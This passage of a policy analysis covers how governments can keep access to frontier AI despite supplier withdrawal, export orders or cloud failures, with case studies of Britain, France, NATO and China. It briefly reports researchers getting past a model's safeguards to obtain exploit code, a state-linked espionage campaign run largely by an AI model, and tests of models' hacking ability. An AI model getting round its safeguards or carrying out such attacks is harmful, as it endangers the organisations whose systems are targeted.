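The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, wants several models available at once because, he told Vincent and other reporters, the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week". But a second contract helps little in an emergency if the agency's software works only with the first company's model. In January, Hegseth ordered modular systems, which are supposed to prevent this by allowing "component replacement at commercial velocity" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*).

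The usual way to make switching models easier is a gateway, a small program that sits between the agency's applications and the models. Each application sends its requests to the gateway in one standard format, and the gateway translates them for whichever model the agency has chosen. Engineers can then switch models by changing a setting instead of rewriting each application. The agency should also keep its own copies of its prompts, test questions and any examples it used for fine-tuning.

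An agency that switches to another supplier's model still has to rewrite prompts, rerun tests and retrain users, and it usually needs a new security review. Fine-tuned weights will not work with a different model, although the agency can use the same examples to train it.

Search indexes are a less obvious source of dependence. To index a report by meaning, software uses a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers. Lists from different models can't be compared, so an agency that changes this model has to re-index its whole library. For 10 million passages of 500 tokens each, that takes about 14 hours at 100,000 tokens a second. An agency can avoid this by indexing with a small open-weight model, which it can keep even if it changes the supplier of the model that writes the answers.

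A second supplier adds cost mainly through duplicated testing and approval, since an agency that pays by the token pays for each request only once. Switching can take minutes if the second model already handles some of the daily work, but months if the agency has only signed a contract for it. The agency usually loses little capability when both suppliers are near the frontier.

### Shared infrastructure sets the limit

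Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of being lost in a given year, and all of them run on one cloud that has a 5% chance of being lost. The agency keeps its access if the cloud survives and at least one supplier does:

*Chance of losing all access = 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.1ⁿ), where n is the number of suppliers*

| Arrangement | Chance of losing all access in a year |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 14.5% |
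| Two suppliers on one cloud | About 6% |
| Three suppliers on one cloud | About 5.1% |
| Two suppliers, each on its own cloud | About 2.1% |
| Two suppliers, both available on two clouds | About 1.2% |

Adding a second supplier on the same cloud removes more than half of the risk. Adding a third removes less than one percentage point, and no number of suppliers on that cloud can bring the risk below the cloud's own 5%. Moving one of two suppliers to a separate cloud reduces the risk much more than adding a third to the same cloud.

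These percentages are invented, and the formula assumes that suppliers fail independently, which may not be true. Several companies could refuse the same use, or one flaw could affect two models built from the same open weights. A 3% chance of an event that removes every supplier at once would raise the three-supplier figure from 5.1% to 7.9%.

The War Department described its May 2026 agreements with eight companies as part of an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". But the companies do different jobs, and some depend on each other.

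| Company | Main contribution | Link that matters in a failure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed models | Microsoft is a large investor |
| Google | Closed models and cloud | Can run its models on its own cloud and chips |
| SpaceX | Closed models (Grok) | Uses NVIDIA chips |
| Reflection | Open-weight models | Rents chips from SpaceX; NVIDIA is an investor |
| NVIDIA | Chips and open-weight models | Most of the others use its chips |
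| Amazon | Cloud | Hosts most of the intelligence agencies' classified models |
| Microsoft | Cloud | Has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI |
| Oracle | Cloud | Uses NVIDIA chips |

The Pentagon has five main sources of models, three of which offer closed frontier models. Reflection has a $6.3 billion deal with SpaceX for access to chips at the Colossus 2 data centre (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). If SpaceX took those chips back for Grok, Reflection's next model might be late, but copies of its models already on government machines would keep running.

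A cloud failure can stop an agency's work the same day, but trouble at NVIDIA would affect the agency only when it needed more chips, because those already installed would keep working. For urgent work, the intelligence agencies would probably gain more from running one of their existing models outside Amazon's cloud than from signing a ninth company.

### Open-weight models as a reserve

An agency that has installed an open-weight model keeps it even if the developer goes bankrupt or objects to how the agency uses it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that holding the weights gives a state more control than any supplier's terms can. This is a good argument for keeping an open-weight model in reserve, but the measurements do not support the paper's other claim, that open models have reached frontier performance.

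Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, shows a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability in October 2026. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months across a broader set of tests between January and May. CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found gaps of four and five months for two Chinese models on short hacking tasks. The estimates probably differ more because of the choice of tests than because of any real disagreement.

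CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) helps show which jobs a reserve could take over, which an average gap in months does not. CAISI downloaded this Chinese model, ran it on its own cloud servers, and compared it with several closed US models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best closed model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced school mathematics | 98.6% | 100% |
| Graduate science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |
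| Fixing faults in real software | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Turning software flaws into attacks | 21.4% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 would be a good backup for answering questions but a poor one for long programming jobs. CAISI keeps the program-rewriting test private, so memorised answers cannot have narrowed the gap on that test, though they may have done so on the public tests.

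The newer Kimi K3 shows the same weakness. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best US models reached step 28.5. An agency that uses a closed model to look for flaws in foreign networks would lose much of that ability if it switched to K3.

These open models are all Chinese, which a US agency may find unacceptable even on an isolated network. The American alternatives are probably further behind. Reflection unveiled Beam on 5 October 2026, and it performed about as well as GLM-5.2 in the company's own tests. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If both comparisons are right, Beam was about ten months behind the closed frontier when it appeared.

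Reflection, Beam's developer, may also be financially fragile. It has agreed to computing deals worth $7.3 billion in total. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects Reflection's annualised revenue to be about $35 million at the end of 2027, with a range from $1 million to $350 million. It also gives Reflection only a 5% chance of having the leading open-weight model before 2028. Beam would remain available if Reflection collapsed, but an agency would have to find its next upgrade elsewhere.

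Michael wants the United States to develop more of its own open models. He told Bloomberg that more than 60% of the AI tokens used in the United States go to Chinese open models, according to the Chinese news report *美超六成AI词元用在中国开源AI模型 美国寻求自研替代方案* (2026). That seems high for all American use, and the report does not explain how he measured it. The report also cites a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, in which 89% of US companies' spending on open models went to Chinese ones. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper Chinese open models.

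Microsoft (2026) argued in an open letter that open weights would give Americans more control over technology they rely on. Microsoft earns money when customers run models in its cloud, but the argument holds for an agency that runs the weights on its own machines.

Open-weight models are free to download, so the main expense of keeping one in reserve is hardware. Inkling, an American open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, has 975 billion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). At one byte per parameter, it fits on a server with eight 141 GB chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need at least three such servers. An agency can use its reserve model every day for easier work, such as translation, which keeps the servers from sitting idle and confirms that the model still runs. Switching to it then takes hours, whereas it could take months if the agency had only a downloaded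 file and no chips to run it on.

### Escrow and copies on government hardware

Under an escrow agreement, a company deposits something valuable with a neutral third party, which hands it over if events listed in the contract occur. For a closed model, the deposit would be an encrypted copy of the weights, along with the software and settings needed to run them. The listed events could include bankruptcy, a sale to a foreign owner, or the end of support without a replacement.

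A company would probably be more willing to let the government open an escrow deposit if the company went bankrupt than if it objected to a use. If the government could open the deposit whenever the company objected, the company could not enforce its limits on use. An escrow agreement is therefore best suited to protecting against a supplier's commercial failure.

A deposit can also fail for practical reasons. The decryption key may be wrong, a software licence may have expired, or the only engineers who understand the system may have left. Once a year, the agency should have someone open the deposit on an isolated machine, start the model and check its answers against a known set. Spies could also steal the deposited copy, so it needs the same protection as the original.

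A working copy on government hardware, like OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos, avoids most of these problems. The supplier cannot switch it off or give its chips to another customer. But it costs much more than a sealed deposit, because the agency has to buy and staff the machines before anything goes wrong.

Both kinds of copy lose value with age. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores about 147 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158 and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, scored 152. K2.6 is probably better than o3, though their margins of error overlap. A closed model held in reserve for more than a year without an update may therefore be no better than one the agency could download for free.

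### Models that the state builds

A government could train its own model from scratch so that no company could withdraw it. Grogan collects estimates of what OpenAI spent on training: about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, $4 million to $5 million for GPT-3, $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4, and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. He also cites research that found costs growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. If that rate had continued from GPT-4.5, a comparable model would cost about $2.4 billion by December 2026. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive expected models to cost $5 billion to $10 billion each by 2025 or 2026.

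The trend may not have continued, because OpenAI used less computing power to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Grogan also points to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with a reported training cost of under $6 million. Such figures usually cover only the final training run. A government starting from nothing would also have to pay for failed experiments, salaries and hardware.

A state laboratory with 2,560 chips, as many as Los Alamos's Venado, would need about 66 days to do the final training run for Kimi K2.5, two years for GPT-5 and more than 15 years for Grok 4. These times assume that each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second. They are based on Epoch AI's estimates that training took about 5.8 trillion trillion operations for Kimi K2.5, 66 trillion trillion for GPT-5 and 500 trillion trillion for Grok 4.

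K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for GPT-5, so following the frontier can take far less computing power than leading it. A state laboratory with one large machine and a very good team might therefore build a useful reserve model. But training it would take months of the machine's time and produce something similar to what the laboratory could download, so it makes sense mainly if the laboratory needs to know exactly what went into the training.

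The US government has chosen a cheaper approach in the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to speed up scientific research with AI. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Reflection will provide models that the department can customise with its own data, in exchange for use of the department's computers. The announcement calls Reflection the "foundational intelligence layer" for all 17 national laboratories.

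This arrangement lets the laboratories change a model and keep it. They will also gain staff who know how to retrain one, which the government would need if it had to manage without a supplier. But the whole system again depends on a single company, which had not yet released a frontier open-weight model when it signed the deal in May. The laboratories would be safer if they ran the same experiments on a second open-weight model from the start.

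### Legal compulsion

The Defense Production Act (DPA) dates from the Korean War. Hegseth apparently dropped his threat to use it against Anthropic, according to Lawfare. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* explains that the act is not limited to weapons or to commandeering, and that its application to AI "can be substantial".

Its clearest power lets the president require a company to fulfil a defence order before any others. If commercial customers were using all of a supplier's chips, the government could have its order served first. This directly remedies lost capacity and costs the government little beyond the price of the service, although the displaced customers may suffer.

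Demands for different terms are harder to judge. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that their legality depends on exactly what the government demands. The Biden administration had already used the Defense Production Act on AI developers. That precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the law does not cover AI at all, but it does not make every demand lawful.

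If the government ordered a company to supply its existing model without a ban on surveillance, it could argue that it wants the same product under different terms. The company could reply that the limits are part of the product. An order to retrain the model so that it stops refusing would be harder to defend, because the company would have to make something it has never offered. The act also lets the government allocate resources, a power that has been largely untested since the Korean War, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

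The government cannot seize the weights under this act. Congress let the government's power to requisition property under it expire in 1953, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense points out.

Most of the remaining powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, and a House bill proposed extending them for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. When the act lapsed in late 2025, agencies could not issue new contracts with priority ratings, but they could arguably still place rated orders under existing rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. An agency that may need priority in a crisis should therefore include the rating in its contract while the law is in force.

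Officials can also pressure a company without ordering it to supply anything. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate. Such a threat may win a concession, but carrying it out would cut the income that pays for the supplier's next model and give every other supplier a reason to limit its dealings with the government.

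### Public ownership or a state-led project

A government could go further and buy a frontier developer, or bring the leading researchers together in a project of its own. The case for this is strongest if AI becomes as important to national security as nuclear weapons. Under either arrangement, elected officials would control the technology directly, and no executive could refuse a lawful order or sell the company. The state could also protect the model weights with security that a business would find too expensive, and put defence work ahead of more profitable products.

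The first objections to government ownership of an AI developer are that it would be expensive and could slow development. Commercial customers now pay for much of the research, and taxpayers would have to replace the revenue from any who left. The government would own the buildings and the current model weights, but it would still need researchers to build the next model. They could leave if they didn't want to work for the government.

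Michael's remark about how often the leader changes is another argument against buying one company. A government that bought the leading developer in January might own the third-best by December, and officials who had defended the purchase would be reluctant to buy from a rival. Merging all the developers into one project would avoid picking the wrong one, but it would also end the competition that lets an agency replace a poor model.

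Public ownership also gives more power to whoever runs the government. A private developer can publicly refuse to help with mass surveillance, as Anthropic did, even if it loses the contract, but the head of a state laboratory could be dismissed for the same refusal. Strong courts and legislative oversight would reduce this danger, but they would have to be in place before the government takes ownership, since it is unlikely to accept new limits once it controls the technology.

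For most agencies, publicly owned hardware is a better choice than a publicly owned developer. An agency with its own accelerators can run closed models under licence and open models without one, and it can switch when a better model appears. A state-led project is easier to justify for a narrow model that no company would build, such as one trained on secret nuclear test data.

### An exit drill

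An agency can test its backup model by switching a real task to it. Suppose a team uses a closed model to extract ships, ports and dates from 400 reports a day, and keeps an open-weight model on its own server as a backup. One morning, the drill's organiser cuts off the team's access to the closed model without warning. A separate group keeps running the closed model on the same reports, so no intelligence is lost if the drill goes badly.

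The organiser should record the time until the reserve model gives its first usable answer and the time until it handles the full workload. The team also runs both models on 200 old reports with known answers. In this example, the closed model gets 92% right, while the reserve model gets 71% because the team wrote its prompts for the closed model. After the team spends five hours editing the prompts, the reserve model gets 84%.

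At 84% accuracy, the reserve gets 64 of the day's 400 reports wrong instead of 32, so reviewers have twice as many errors to find. Speed may be a bigger problem, because a server that processes 25 reports an hour needs 16 hours to process all 400. A team that has to finish in 12 hours can do only 300, and should decide before a crisis which 100 can wait.

The agency needs to set its pass marks beforehand, for example a usable answer within four hours and at least 80% accuracy by the end of the day. It should repeat the drill after any major change to either model, and simulate different failures. If it blocks the whole cloud instead of one model, it may find that the gateway, the staff logins or the only copy of the prompts was in that cloud, so staff can't use the reserve model even though it is still running.

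Some tasks will fail the drill even after the team has fixed the prompts and added hardware. For those, the agency can pay for a second closed model on separate infrastructure, or keep enough people in practice to do the work by hand.

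## Access in other countries

A foreign government that relies on American models can lose access to them in all the same ways. The US government can also order the supplier to stop serving foreigners, as it did in June 2026.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations that look for flaws in important software. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older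 models stayed available.

| Date | US government's decision | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | Fable: the public worldwide. Mythos 5: selected organisations |
| 12 June | Licence required for any foreign national | No customers |
| 26 June | Exemption for certain trusted partners using Mythos 5 | Mythos 5: a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn | Unchanged until the next day |
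| 1 July | None | Fable: the public worldwide. Mythos 5: still mainly US organisations |

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with the report could repeat the test. The company then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

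Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers items that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce used these grounds to restrict all foreigners worldwide, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

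It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights. The Commerce Department's export bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct their source code. The possibility of copying may therefore not be enough to make remote access an export.

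Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority for the Commerce Department's controls plausible. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later. It can still revoke access when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Rasser counts 18 days of lost service in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). The damage was probably limited for most customers, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and they could go back to an older model. Foreign organisations that wanted Mythos waited longer. Before the order, Anthropic had given access to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including power and water suppliers, so they could scan their own systems for flaws (The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss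 AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026)). The European Union received an offer of access in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 1 July it was still negotiating.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" afterwards (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). French President Emmanuel Macron used that week's G7 summit to promote a scheme for "trusted partners". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

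Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The facts support him, since American customers lost the models too and the stated concern was a security flaw. But this offers little reassurance to an ally planning its defences, because the officials who wrote the order either did not think about allied users or decided that they could wait, and the same could happen in a future emergency.

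### The argument of "Sovereign by necessity?"

Two University of Surrey researchers published the fullest response to the episode in August. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, that another state can revoke this access, and that few countries could build a replacement.

Their evidence for the first claim starts with an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations, and the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company network, at about £65 an attempt. Eighteen months earlier, models had made almost no progress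 on it. Defenders can use the same skills. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and engineers fixed it before attackers could exploit it.

This evidence shows more clearly that AI matters in cyber conflict than that defenders need the latest model. The espionage campaign succeeded against only a few of its targets, and the account comes from the company whose model the attackers used. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that basic security failings still cause most successful intrusions, and that an older model can sort logs, review code and rank patches by urgency. Frontier models matter most for finding unknown flaws.

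Withdrawing access also affects defenders more than attackers. A hospital or power company that obeys an export rule loses the model, while an attacker can open a commercial account under a false identity, or download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

The third claim is the best supported. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and all 50 of the top-ranked foundation models come from those two countries. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Money alone does not make a country independent. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it still uses American chips and had to accept limits on its cooperation with China. About 70% of the national AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security involve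 a foreign partner, usually an American one.

### What each layer would have done in June

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend six partial protections: guaranteed access, domestic inference, open-weight reserves, regional pooling, talent, and basic cyber resilience.

A guarantee of access has to come from the US government, because a supplier cannot keep its own promise of access if an export order forces it to cut customers off. A guarantee would cost little money, although the US government may want concessions in return, as it did from the United Arab Emirates. If the United States had promised its allies 30 days' notice, they would not have lost access in June, because the dispute ended after 18 days. But no administration is likely to sign such a promise without an exception for emergencies, and officials treated the June dispute as an emergency. A more realistic aim is a list of allied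 agencies that would be exempt from any restriction from the day it takes effect. The Commerce Department drew up a list of trusted partners in two weeks under pressure, so it could prepare one in advance.

Even a signed guarantee of access may not be enough. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to GPS, which the United States could deny to others in a crisis. Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

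Domestic inference means running models on machines that the country controls. The paper estimates that this costs tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. At the earlier rough price of $15 million a rack, $100 million buys six racks, excluding the building and staff. Six racks are more than enough for a ministry whose 50,000 staff use a chat service, but less than half of what it would need if each active user had ten agents. The estimate is reasonable for a government's most sensitive work but too low for a whole government and its power companies.

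Hardware alone would not have preserved access in June. The order applied to the supplier, so customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost them too. A licensed copy of the weights on a foreign government's own machines would have kept running, but the licence requirement also covered transfers within a foreign country, so lawyers would have had to decide whether the agency holding the copy could pass it to another user.

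An export order cannot switch off an open-weight model that is already on a country's own machines. If Anthropic's tests of Kimi K2.7 are right, a model held in reserve this way would have been good enough for the task that caused the June order. It would have been much weaker at the work organisations wanted Mythos for. In July, British and American government testers tried the newer Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in a browser component. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20.

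This reserve also has political risks. In July, two groups of technology companies publicly objected to reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models. Beijing could also stop its firms from publishing future ones. Woodward and Rogoyski sensibly advise governments to store the weights themselves and to own enough hardware to run them. They also advise using two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries. A defence ministry can hardly use suppliers from different countries, because the only producers are the United States and China, and no NATO member would send secrets to a Chinese company's servers. It could run Chinese weights on an isolated network if its security officials allowed that.

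Regional pooling spreads the cost of hardware. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. Together they would have at most 500,000, fewer than the roughly 550,000 at Colossus 2, a single American site. The processors are imported, and European industry pays about twice the American price for electricity. Pooling also works badly when every member needs the machines at once, as would happen if an export order cut off every member on the same day, so the members would have to agree beforehand whose work goes first.

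Spending on talent and testing, at tens of millions of dollars a year, takes longer to produce results. Britain had made this investment by June. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so British officials were unusually well placed to judge whether the reported flaw was serious. Their knowledge did not keep the model available, but officials in a country without it would not have known whether to object.

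Basic cyber resilience, such as installing patches and replacing default passwords, is the only layer that the June order could not have affected. Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent on it almost certainly protects a poorer country more than a pound spent on training models. They are probably right, although patching cannot fix a flaw that no defender has found. A small state that can afford only two of the six layers should choose basic security and a modest open-weight reserve, because it can keep both without anyone's permission.

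### Britain

Britain has mainly tried to be a favoured customer of American companies. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The memoranda are not legally binding, so they would not oblige either company to keep supplying a model.

The UK Ministry of Defence has bought cloud services and software. In September 2025, it announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for an air-gapped cloud. It later awarded Palantir a contract worth about £240 million for data analysis software. A US export order could not switch off software already installed in the air-gapped cloud, but it would block new versions.

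Britain's other asset is the AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release under voluntary arrangements with the developers. This access lets officials learn what a model can do and warn others about it, but it does not give an army headquarters or an intelligence agency a model to use. The access also turned out to depend on the US government.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, although similar American bodies had received it, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had checked them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior official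 who said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the launch of Fable in June, when the institute and the US government had both tested the safeguards in the preceding weeks. The US government may have tested them first, but nobody had announced such a rule.

The policy lasted less than three weeks after it became public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US had dropped its request (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that testing before release would continue. He said he was "very confident" of testing the latest models but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before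 release*).

Britain regained its access through diplomacy, which fits Woodward and Rogoyski's view that its remaining exposure is "chiefly diplomatic rather than technical". But the companies and the US government both gain from the institute's work, because it is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. A country with less to offer could not expect the same result.

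The government is also supporting domestic alternatives. A consortium of British firms planned to release an open-weight national model in late 2026, trained on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. RUSI describes what may be the same project, a plan by an industry coalition that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Calling it "frontier" is optimistic, because Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, about twice as many chips as Los Alamos's Venado, so on the assumptions used earlier it would need almost a year for GPT-5's final training run alone. A model trained on it could still be a useful reserve outside US and Chinese control.

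### France

France has placed more emphasis on having a domestic supplier. In January 2026, the Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops language models. The agreement gives the armed forces, the ministry's departments and associated bodies such as the atomic energy commission access to Mistral's models and services. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, manages the agreement, and the models run on French infrastructure.

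The ministry also opened a classified AI supercomputer, Asgard, in September 2025 at the Mont-Valérien fort outside Paris. Military engineers can use it to train and run models on secret data without sending anything to a commercial cloud. Most of the six layers are meant to approximate this combination of a domestic developer and a classified machine.

An order like the one in June would not have affected Mistral's models, but France gives up some capability by relying on them. If the 50 top-ranked models are all American or Chinese, none of them is Mistral's. French staff can summarise documents or search secret files with a somewhat weaker model, but a French team looking for unknown flaws in foreign networks may be at a real disadvantage.

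France also still depends on American hardware. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a US company, built Asgard with the French telecoms firm Orange. An American ban on chip sales would leave the machine running but make it hard to expand or replace. France would therefore have years to respond to a cut-off, rather than the minutes a user of an American chat service may have.

The approach also carries a commercial risk. Mistral has to compete with much richer rivals, and the French armed forces are one of its customers. If Mistral failed or a foreign firm bought it, the ministry would have to find its next models elsewhere. A second model on Asgard, even a foreign open-weight one, would make that change easier.

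### NATO

NATO has no AI developer and buys shared services for its members. In 2025 it bought a version of Palantir's Maven for the command that runs its military operations. That November, its communications agency signed a contract with Google Cloud for an air-gapped cloud at the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre in Poland, which studies lessons from the war in Ukraine.

Like the planned American model exchanges, a shared system avoids repeated approvals and tests, which the smaller of NATO's 32 members might never finish alone. It also lets officers from different countries work with the same tool. Each member still decides which of its secrets to put into the system, so the model may have access to much less than its users collectively know.

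The June order restricted access by nationality, which poses a particular problem for an alliance because most staff at a NATO headquarters are foreigners under American law. If a similar order had applied to a model at the centre in Poland, an American officer could have used it while a Polish colleague could not. The exemption of 26 June covered the foreign employees of certain trusted partners, but the partners that received Mythos were American organisations. NATO should therefore ask for an exemption that names the alliance and covers everyone who works for it, regardless of nationality.

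| | Main source of AI | Where the sensitive work runs | What a US export order could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | American companies | British sites, including an air-gapped Google cloud | New models, updates and support |
| France | Mistral | French infrastructure, including Asgard | New chips and parts |
| NATO | American companies | Shared systems, including an air-gapped Google cloud | New versions, support and perhaps use by non-American staff |

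The air-gapped clouds in Britain and Poland are less independent than their isolation suggests. They protect secrets well and keep an installed model running through a short dispute like the one in June. In a year-long dispute, however, the British and NATO systems would fall further behind each month unless their managers had prepared an open-weight replacement. The French ministry could still get new models from Mistral.

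### China

China is the only other country whose own companies build models close to the frontier. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that US experts think China is perhaps six months or less behind in models but probably years behind in making advanced chips. China's armed forces can use a strong model without an American company's permission, but they may struggle to get enough hardware to run it.

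Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos went further and described China's AI companies and armed forces as already working closely together. The best public check on this claim is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. "Military-civil fusion" is Beijing's policy of using civilian technology and research for defence. The researchers collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024 and looked up the winners.

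They found 1,560 organisations that had won contracts, including 338 that had won at least two. State-owned defence groups and their research institutes remained leading suppliers, but about three-quarters of the 338 were "nontraditional vendors", companies that reported no state ownership. Most of these were founded in 2010 or later. One of the most successful was iFlytek Digital, an offshoot of a company known for speech recognition and translation.

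The findings support part of the Los Alamos claim. The PLA clearly buys AI from a wide range of civilian firms, including young ones, as well as the old state arsenals. But 1,222 of the winners, or 78%, appear only once in two years. A single contract may be the start of a close partnership or the sale of one piece of software. Many small suppliers could even indicate fragmentation, since each may build a separate tool for a separate unit, much as the American services did with their early chatbots.

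Award notices are also limited evidence. They list the buyer and the winner, but not whether the product worked, whether soldiers used it, or whether the winner resold another company's model. The PLA can leave its most sensitive purchases out of public notices. Counting contracts also gives a translation program the same weight as a large targeting system. The dataset therefore cannot show that Chinese forces use AI better than American ones. The United States would look similarly integrated to a foreign researcher who counted its contracts with technology firms.

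The notices also end in December 2024, a month before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the open-weight model that made it famous. In October 2025 Reuters examined later research papers, patents and procurement records and found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's model family. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek and could carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour.

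Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and estimated that human planners would need 48 hours. By that estimate the system is 3,600 times faster, but the humans would spend only about 17 seconds on each scenario. That is too little time to plan a battle, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of either set of assessments. Like the early American trials, it measures speed because that is easy to measure.

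These records show that the Chinese military wants to use open-weight models, but they do not prove that the developers are helping, since an army engineer can download DeepSeek's weights and adapt them without telling the company. A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence services, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and related bodies. The official did not publish the evidence. The figure may be consistent with Reuters' dozen tenders, because one record can mention a company many times and the official counted a wider group of organisations.

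A developer's cooperation matters less to the PLA than it would to the Pentagon, because the PLA can run published weights on a closed network without negotiating a usage policy or risking that a supplier withdraws them. A willing developer would also provide engineers, early access to new models, and versions trained on military data. The procurement records do not show how much of this help the PLA gets, so the close integration that the Los Alamos scientists described is plausible for the best Chinese developers but unproven.
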